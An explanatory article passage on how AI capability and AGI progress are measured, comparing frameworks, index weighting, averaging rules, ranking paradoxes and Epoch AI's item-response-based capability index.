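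Each ability's points are split among smaller parts. Reasoning, for instance, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding what other people know or believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses).

The framework lists tasks with examples, and people grade models on them by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes name existing benchmarks as evidence, but they usually treat a good score on one as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to reword questions in case a model was trained on the originals. This approach makes the framework harder to game than a fixed benchmark and easier to improve when a better test appears. But two careful graders could give the same model different totals. The researchers accept this and suggest that readers judge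 whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

They leave out physical skills such as movement and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the body. They also leave out economic value, pointing out that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. A robot that could assemble furniture might therefore take Thompson's countdown to 100% without adding any points in this framework. Long-term memory storage, however, is worth ten points in this framework, while Thompson added one point in November 2025 for a new method that lets models keep learning after training.

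The table is more informative than the totals. A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from visual and auditory processing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. Memory storage didn't improve. The table gives no reason to think that a model's memory will improve just because its mathematics did, so the rise from 27% to 57% is not a good basis for expecting the remaining 43 points to come at the same speed.

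### Nine scales and no total

The OECD published a trial version of its indicators in June 2025. They cover nine abilities, each rated from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for AI that can do everything people can do in that area. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI at level 3 for four abilities (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 for the other five (social interaction; problem solving; critical thinking; handling objects; and robotic intelligence).

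The OECD uses good tests where they exist and relies on experts elsewhere. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says that many areas lack good tests, including creativity and social interaction. The same chapter says that AI at a given level can do "all aspects" of what the level describes, whereas the overview requires only "most aspects". For language, the experts placed large language models on the border between levels 2 and 3, because the models still made things up and reasoned poorly, and then gave them level 3 for meeting most of the description. Under the "all aspects" rule, the models would have got level 2.

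The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It doesn't give a percentage of the way there, and there is a good reason not to. The nine ratings average 2.44, which is 49% of 5. But every scale starts at 1, and measuring progress from there gives 36%. Neither percentage is correct, because nobody has shown that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from level 4 to level 5.

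The bigger problem with these ratings is their age. The experts fixed them in November 2024, before OpenAI released o3. *From PISA to AI*, a 2025 blog post by the team behind the indicators, promised to rate such "reasoning models" in the next edition and to update the scales in early 2026. In June 2026, the project's OECD home page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented a new measure of how exposed jobs are to AI, but no new ratings. According to *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), that measure uses the indicators to compare each job's requirements with "current" AI capabilities. If it relies on the published levels, those capabilities are from November 2024 and well out of date.

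### Which AI has the score?

AGI.CLOCK lists the best AI score on each benchmark without naming the model behind it, so the six scores may belong to several models. Suppose one model scores 90% in mathematics and 60% in programming, another scores the reverse, and people score 80% in both. The best AI scores are then above the human score in both subjects, although each model is above it in only one. "All six at once" therefore means that all six records stood on the same day, even if no single model held them all.

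Thompson says openly in a September 2026 note that no single system has to have every ability, as long as each one has been shown somewhere. The OECD also rates the field as a whole, and no single system had all the ratings in its table. The level 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, while language models are typically at level 2. The level 2 for problem solving is based on older, rule-based software, and *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1.

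That is fine for some purposes. A government that wants to know which kinds of work AI might affect doesn't need the same system to write the letters and plan the deliveries. It is less convincing as evidence of *general* intelligence, which most people take to mean one system that can switch between different kinds of tasks. People can connect several systems, but then they need to test the combination. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by grading one model at a time.

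### The last few percent

The 99% on Thompson's page doesn't indicate whether the last 1% will take three months or ten years. That 1% is mainly furniture assembly, described in a September 2026 note as "fine motor assembly of multi-step physical tasks at average-human reliability". According to another note a month later, the final 1% rested on a single demonstration. Those are very different requirements, since a robot that succeeds once on video may fail the next nine times. The page's checklist already has a tick for IKEA furniture in 2026, but a November note lists that milestone as still open. Other notes from the same autumn list the ability to feel temperature and texture as unfinished.

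Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an AI could score 90% on their scale while scoring zero on long-term memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia, and its users would have to explain the job again every morning. They write that the total "could be misleading" for this reason and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it. Other ways of averaging the ten scores would lower the total more for such a gap.

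### The case for writing it down

Despite these faults, a bad published definition is more useful than a vague unwritten one, because critics can say what is wrong with it. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that people keep changing the criteria for AGI as AI masters new tasks, which makes arguments about how close it is impossible to settle. AGI.CLOCK's 5% is an example of a figure that critics can check. The site prints its human scores next to the AI scores and invites corrections, so anyone can find the weak baseline, replace it and recalculate the result in a few minutes. Thompson's method is much looser, but readers can still compare the notes and see that a silver medal counted for more than a gold.

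The separate scores are also more useful to developers than a total like "57%", because a zero for memory storage identifies a specific problem to work on. The OECD's overview similarly explains what AI would need to do to reach the next level on each scale. For vision, that includes improving from its own feedback and coping with large changes in lighting.

None of this helps much if nobody updates the results. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though anyone with the task list and enough patience could use their method to grade a newer model.

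## How does the rule for combining scores change the answer?

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% by adding up its scores on ten abilities. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combined almost the same ten scores differently and got 24%. Both calculations are correct. Reducing several test scores to one number requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can more than halve the result.

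### The case for one number

A combined score gives someone choosing among dozens of models a place to start, since few people can remember nine or ten results for each. Artificial Analysis calls its Intelligence Index a "helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". The company accepts that the index may not suit every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing models than any other combined measure. This is a strong claim, and the company has a commercial interest in it because it uses the index to promote itself.

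The more modest case for combining scores is a good one. Luck or a fault in one test affects an average over several tests less than it affects a single result, and a developer gains less by tuning a model to one of the tests. Epoch AI adds that a combined scale allows comparisons over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, uses the Artificial Analysis index as "a broad check on a model release", but warns that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it.

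People combine results even when no one publishes an index. A buyer who reads nine scores and picks a model has weighted them in some way. If the weights are published, readers can at least criticize them, as they can a published definition of AGI.

### Nine benchmarks and their weights

Version 5.0.1 of the index, current since November 2026, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories. Each category counts for 25%.

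| Category | Benchmark | Tasks or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office projects) | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA (routine work across business apps) | 657 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long professional documents) | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 66 | 10% |
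| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics problems) | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (factual questions): accuracy | 3,000 | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1: avoiding hallucination | the same 3,000 | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 1,000 | 10% |

Even when categories count equally, the result depends on where Artificial Analysis draws the boundaries between them. If it merged Science and General and kept the categories equal, coding would rise from 25% to 33% of the index without anyone deciding that coding mattered more. In October 2026, the company moved GDP.pdf from General to Knowledge Work and halved its weight.

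Individual tasks have very different weights in the index. The 40 CritPt problems make up 10% of the index, so each is worth a quarter of a point. The 657 AutomationBench tasks make up 5%, so one CritPt problem counts as much as about 33 AutomationBench tasks.

A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on how much its scores vary between models, as well as on its weight. If every model scored the same on a test, that test would not affect their order, whatever its weight. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis leaves out 30 that seven frontier models solved on every attempt. For two models that both solve those 30, leaving them out multiplies the gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75. At a weight of 10%, the remaining 40 problems therefore separate such models as much as the full set would at 17.5%. Dropping problems that no longer distinguish the best models is sensible,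 but a reader who looks only at the weights won't notice the effect.

### Turning an Elo rating into a score

Most of the nine benchmarks produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which has no natural zero or maximum, so Artificial Analysis has to convert it:

score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. A rating of 500 scores 0%, and a rating of 2,500 scores 100%. The company fixes one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at a rating of 1,000, which gives that model 25% by definition.

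In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1,720 on AA-Briefcase, 146 points above Claude Fable 5. Under the standard Elo formula, a lead of that size means winning about 70% of comparisons. The index converts the two ratings to 61.0% and 53.7% and gives them a weight of 15%, so a clear advantage in office work amounts to only about 1.1 index points. The company has since changed how it calculates the ratings.

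Replacing 2,000 with 4,000 in the formula would halve the gap to about 0.55 points, so the divisor acts as a second weight. The 500 matters less, because changing it shifts every model's score by the same amount, except for models at the ends of the scale.

These choices can change which of two models ranks higher. In an invented example, Model A solves 72% of coding tasks and has a rating of 1,300 for office work, while Model B solves 60% and has a rating of 1,500.

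| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, (Elo − 500) / 2000 | 56.0 | 55.0 | A |
| Coding 40%, office work 60%, same conversion | 52.8 | 54.0 | B |
| Equal weights, (Elo − 1000) / 1000 | 51.0 | 55.0 | B |

With the first conversion, A is 12 points ahead in coding and B is 10 points ahead in office work, so A leads overall if coding has more than 10/22 of the weight, or about 45%. A buyer could use that break-even figure more easily than the totals, since most buyers know roughly whether coding is more than half of what they need.

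### All-or-nothing grading

GDP.pdf has 1,275 grading criteria for its 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. The index counts only answers that meet every criterion. Artificial Analysis also publishes the average share of criteria met, but doesn't use it in the index.

Suppose a model meets each of 13 criteria 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will meet all 13 in 0.9¹³, or 25%, of its answers. If it improves to 95% on each criterion, it will meet all 13 in 51% of its answers, so a 5-point gain on each criterion produces a 26-point gain in the share of answers that meet them all. Real mistakes probably cluster in the same answers, which would make the difference between the two gains smaller.

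The two measures can rank models differently. A model that misses one of the 13 criteria in every task meets 92% of the criteria but scores zero in the index. Another might answer half the tasks perfectly and meet only 8 of the 13 criteria in each of the rest, which would give it 81% of the criteria and an index score of 50%. A lawyer who checks every draft might prefer the first model, but a firm that wants answers it can send out unchanged would get none from that model.

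Several other tests in the index have similar rules. In FrontierCode, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the model breaks something it should have left alone. The index itself averages scores across tests, so a model can make up for weak science with strong coding, even though twelve correct details in a GDP.pdf task can't make up for one wrong one.

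### What a wrong answer costs

AA-Omniscience has two entries in the index because a model that doesn't know an answer can either guess or decline. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave an answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%.

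In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest the company had measured, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% against 63.6%. Which of them did better depends on the price of a wrong answer:

| Rule | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 67.2 | 65.4 | Fable 5.1 |
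| Correct answers minus wrong ones | about 43 | about 43 | Neither |
| Points under the current index weights | 8.1 | 8.4 | Fable 5 |

Fable 5.1 would lead only if accuracy counted more than five times as much as avoiding hallucination. In the index, accuracy counts twice as much.

Under this rule, a program that declined every question would earn 5 index points without knowing anything, because it would never hallucinate. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also earn 5. Scoring the two equally might be reasonable for medical advice, but it would make no sense for a pub quiz.

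### Averages that allow less compensation

Even with the scores and weights settled, there are many ways to take an average. Mathematicians group the common ones into a family called the power mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with equal weights, it is

M_p = ((*s*₁^p + … + *s*ₙ^p) / *n*)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. The lower *p* is, the more the weak scores matter. If all the scores are equal, every value of *p* gives the same answer.

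Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, is a good real example because its category scores are uneven but none is zero. Raschka lists them as 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General.

| Value of *p* | Name | How to calculate it | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by *n* | 26 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the *n*th root | 24 |
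| −1 | Harmonic mean | Divide *n* by the sum of 1/*s* | 22 |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | Take the lowest score | 13 |

One more point in any category would add 0.25 to the arithmetic mean. With the geometric mean, a point in Science would add about 0.44 and a point in Knowledge Work only 0.14. With the minimum, only Science would count.

The geometric mean makes most sense when a job needs every step to succeed. A model that gets each of two independent steps right 80% of the time will finish the job 64% of the time. One that scores 100% on the first step and 60% on the second will finish it 60% of the time, though both average 80%. The arithmetic mean suits separate jobs better, where failing at one doesn't affect the other.

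### From 58% to 24%

Fourati argues that general intelligence is more like the job in which every step has to succeed. Human abilities depend on one another (weak working memory holds back reasoning, for instance), and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. A low *p* fits that view better than the arithmetic mean does, but Fourati averages the power mean over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one.

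Fourati used an earlier version of the ten scores, in which GPT-5 had a total of 58%:

| Way of averaging | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

The zeros in the lower rows come from zeros in the data. GPT-5 scored nothing for long-term memory storage, and multiplying by zero gives zero however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a "floor" of 0.000001, or a millionth of the human level, and describes this as too small to affect the other scores. That is true, but it has a large effect on the result. These are the figures for GPT-5 with the current scores, which total 57%:

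| Number used in place of zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no floor) | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 15% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 48% |

Each tenfold increase in the floor raises the geometric mean by about a quarter, because the calculation takes a tenth root and the tenth root of 10 is 1.26.

There is no good reason to prefer a floor of a millionth to a floor of a hundredth. Hendrycks and colleagues' summary gives each ability in whole points out of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish a model with no memory storage from one with 1% of the human ability. So 23% and 36% are both reasonable answers under Fourati's method. A floor of 0.1 is harder to defend, since it would add a whole point that the graders did not give.

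When the floor is tiny, that one zero explains most of the fall. GPT-5 averages about 45% over the more forgiving half of the range, from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1, and almost 0% over the stricter half, so its average over the whole range is about 23%.

Fourati considers even 24% an upper bound, because the ten scores are themselves averages of smaller parts. For example, GPT-5 got 70% for reasoning, but the geometric mean of reasoning's five parts is only 5%. That mean is so low because GPT-5 got another zero, on a part worth a tenth of the reasoning points. A floor of 0.01 would raise it to 35%.

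Fourati also defends the low figures by noting that they resemble scores on hard reasoning tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it uses a different test for each model, and a share of puzzles solved isn't a share of general intelligence. By June 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 85%, but this did not show that AI had 85% of the abilities needed for general intelligence.

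The stricter number thus reflects a choice as much as the plain average does. Fourati recommends reporting both, which is good advice because a large difference between them shows that the model has a serious gap somewhere. Readers can then look at the ten scores to find it.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

Another approach uses only the order in which each test ranks the models, so it needs no conversions or floors. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Stanford's HELM takes this approach, ranking models by win rate, which is how often a model beats another model on a test.

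Elections have a well-known difficulty, however. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule always gives a consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings go into it.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter decides the outcome regardless of the others.
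- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank A against B, and not on where they put C.

Win rates break the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests and three models, which a fourth model, D, then joins:

| Number of tests | Order of three models | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

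With only A, B and C in the comparison, A and B tie with 10 wins each. Adding D puts B ahead of A by 19 wins to 16, even though A, B and C stay in the same order on every test. This happens because B beats D on all nine tests and A beats it on only six. (The paper gives A 17 wins, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

Comparing the models in pairs, by which one wins more tests, doesn't identify a best model here. A beats B on six of the nine tests, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no model beats both of the others.

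In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found both problems in real results. They used HELM's data on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, and ranked models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length of output. Among 15 models tested on world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than any of the 15, Claude fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's place on speed but not GPT-3.5's. Adding a model caused such swaps in 44 of the 57 subjects.

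The researchers also found circular majorities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, in 51 subjects. That count exaggerates the problem, because they searched many combinations to find these cycles. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of all the combinations they tested. The rate was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Cycles mostly arise when a ranking combines qualities that conflict.

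Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions that rule out such circles. Under one condition, the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measure has one top model and the others rank lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of measures is odd, even when different models come top on different measures. In one MMLU subject, for example, each of three models came first on one of accuracy, speed and length, but one version of GPT-4 beat each of the other two models on two of the three measures.

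When the majorities do form a circle, the researchers recommend a shortlist, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside it. They tried their approach on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 datasets, a winner but no full ranking on 21, and a shortlist on 18 of the remaining 19.

Averaging scores avoids Arrow's result because scores contain information about the size of each gap, but it has a similar weakness. Adding random errors to a test's answer key should leave the models in the same order on that test, but it shrinks the gaps between them, so the test has less influence on the average. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. In both groups, the more the tests disagreed with one another, the more an irrelevant change could alter the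 final ranking. They looked for the largest change possible, so their results show the worst case rather than the typical one. A benchmark can be perfectly stable if all its tests rank the models identically, but any one of those tests would then give the same ranking.

For most of the Artificial Analysis index, adding a model can't change the order of two older ones, because each keeps its own scores. Elo ratings are an exception, because each new model adds comparisons that can change older ratings. So when Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes that model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index. The older totals then don't change, but the index compares ratings from different dates.

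### When the rule doesn't matter

If one model scores at least as well as another on every part, and better on at least one, no reasonable rule will rank it lower. Changing the weights, *p* or the floor can't reverse their order.

In the scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and level on the other three. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and Fourati's measure all rank GPT-5 first, and the minimum gives a tie at zero. The choice of rule affects only the size of the lead, which is 31 points in Fourati's arithmetic means and 17 in the stricter measure.

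Among newer models, Claude Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis's industry indices, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Below the top tier, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2 ranked in a different order from one industry to the next. Fable 5 therefore came first whichever industry a buyer cared about most, but the order of the models further down depended on that choice. Each industry index also combines several results, so a model can lead all six and still lose on an individual test.

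A clear win also depends on how each part is scored and which parts are included. All-or-nothing grading can reverse the ranking on a single test, as the GDP.pdf example shows, and adding a test can end a clean sweep. If ten tests were unrelated and two models were equally likely to win each one, one model would win all ten only once in 512 comparisons. But Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that results on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, sometimes almost along a single line. This makes clean sweeps much more common than they would be if the tests were unrelated.

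## Can statistics put every model on one scale of general capability?

A weighted average like the Artificial Analysis index requires every model to take the same tests. That works for a company that runs its own tests on current models, but not for comparing models released years apart, because few have taken both the old tests and the new ones. Each test can also only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

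The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve both problems. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of "general capability" that combines 41 benchmarks. It is based on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and test difficulty together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different exams. An "item" is normally one question, marked right or wrong. Epoch AI instead uses the score on a whole benchmark, because developers often don't publish the answers to individual questions.

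### One formula for every score

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As capability rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve, climbing quickly in the middle and slowly near 0% and 100%. The slope determines how steep the middle is.

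Nobody can observe these three numbers directly, so Epoch AI infers them from the scores. This is possible because some models have taken more than one test. Suppose that tests P and Q both have a slope of 0.1, and that model X scores 73% on P and 50% on Q. By the formula, X is 10 points above P's difficulty and level with Q's, so Q is 10 points harder than P. Model Y has taken only Q, and scores 73%. It is therefore 10 points above Q and 20 above P, and should score about 88% on P.

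Real scores never fit together so neatly. In the original version of the method, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

### Two models with no test in common

Epoch AI has published the numbers for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the older version of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The two benchmarks are equally difficult but have different slopes.

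| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 145.4 | 145.4 |
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

To get from a score *s* back to a capability, the formula can be turned round:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

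Suppose model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%. Its capability is then 145.4 + ln(0.39/0.61)/0.08, or about 139.8. Model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, which gives 145.4 + ln(0.72/0.28)/0.21, or about 149.9. B is therefore about 10 points more capable, although the two models have no test in common.

You could not see this from the raw scores alone. If B had scored 72% on WeirdML instead, its capability would have been about 157, because reaching 72% on a test with a shallow slope takes a much larger advantage.

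An estimate from a single score is also very rough. Suppose WeirdML results typically differ from the expected score by 10 percentage points in the middle of the range. That error moves the estimated capability by about 5 points. Epoch AI's method assumes smaller errors near the ends of the range, in this case about 2 percentage points at a score of 99%. But the curve is so flat there that even this error moves the estimate by about 25 points.

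For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. A model that scored 95% on every test would get no ECI until someone ran it on harder ones.

### Anchors and intervals

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 means "as capable as GPT-5", but it doesn't mean 15% more capable than a model at 130.

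In November 2026, Epoch AI switched from looking for one best set of capabilities and difficulties to a Bayesian method, which estimates how probable different sets are, given the scores. The method starts by treating all values within a wide range as equally likely, and it uses no information about a model's developer, release date or training. The published ECI is the average of a model's plausible capability values, with a 90% interval that leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

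According to Alexander Barry's staff page at Epoch AI, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Each plausible set of values covers all the models, so researchers can count how often one model ranks above another. This is more informative than checking whether the models' intervals overlap, because a mistake about one benchmark's difficulty may shift both models' scores in the same direction.

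The two anchors no longer have intervals, but exactly how capable GPT-5 is remains uncertain. The other models' intervals now describe their distance from the anchors. In a table from before the change, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 an interval of 147 to 156 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 161, an interval of 158 to 169, so the uncertainty was large compared with the gaps between leading models.

### What Epoch AI still has to choose

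Benchmarks with steep slopes and a difficulty close to a model's own level affect its ECI most. Epoch AI doesn't set the weights by hand, which removes one of the arbitrary choices behind a weighted average.

The choice of benchmarks still matters just as much. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. They also think their collection probably leaned towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo ratings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Excluding them avoids the awkward conversion Artificial Analysis has to make for AA-Briefcase, but it also loses some evidence.

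The index, like a weighted average, lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be very capable in its field.

The formula still describes the data fairly well. Ho and colleagues' version accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. This was an easy test, because the formula had been fitted to those same scores.

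A harder test was to predict METR's time horizon, a measure of task length. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Capability scores and time horizons both rise over time, which probably explains part of the match. But scores on single benchmarks also rise over time, and most of them predicted time horizons less well.

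### How similar are the rankings?

One number can describe a model well only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and in general they do. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs (15, according to the analysis further down the same page) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests with that correlation will agree on which of two models is better about 77% of the time.

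More surprisingly, it made little difference whether two tests covered the same subject. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. These medians correspond to about 80% and 75% agreement.

Researchers often study such patterns with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

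Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to models with at least eight scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first component accounted for about half the variation. All the main benchmarks had positive weights of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest part of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model with a high value on this component is good at more or less everything. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

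*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in Artificial Analysis's data. It applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this as evidence of a general capability, but it also criticizes the benchmarks, arguing that ten tests that mostly measure the same thing must leave a lot out. The paper is promoting a new set of tests, but the criticism is fair, because high correlations can result from a general ability in the models or from researchers writing similar tests.

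### Models from different years

Pooling AI models from different years produces high correlations even between tests that have little in common, because almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2019 on almost any test. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, those with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. Its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, whereas one reading test in the same study covers only models released since December 2024.

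In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. The "G" refers to general intelligence. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. In studies of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores.

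Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. For those 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77%. A model that was good for its date on one test was usually good for its date on the others, so release dates explain only part of the pattern.

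The "fall" in the title is much less certain. Krakauer divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. The first component's share was 92% from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next six months, and 64% after that, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised.

But the last period contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Random numbers for four models on four tests would give a first component of around 60% on average, so we can conclude almost nothing from 64%. Saturation could also have lowered the figure, because correlations tend to shrink when most models score near the top. When Krakauer added the models one at a time without dropping the old ones, the first component stayed above 90%.

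Krakauer also removed the first component from the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. The correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign of specialised abilities under the general one. The average doesn't show that, because when five tests contribute almost equally to the first component, the remainders add up to nearly zero and their correlations have to average about −0.25 whatever the tests measure.

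Scores on hard mathematics correlated with scores on hard science, and scores on simple arithmetic problems correlated with scores on short programming tasks. But the correlation between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, and both figures come from a handful of models.

### Claudiness

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was much smaller than the first and only borderline statistically significant. It had positive weights for tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights for two visual tests and the hardest part of FrontierMath. The theme wasn't obvious until someone at Epoch AI said, "it's Claude", and Epoch AI's post calls the component "Claudiness". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

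Later data show something similar to this borderline result, which on its own could have been a coincidence. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude models did better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than expected from their general ECI, though the mathematics gap was perhaps narrowing. In September, GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the versions of the index used in these comparisons, one for each field. The calculation keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the tests in one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a Math ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

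| | General ECI | Field with a reported score | ECI in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Mathematics | 170 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Software engineering | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Software engineering | 167 |

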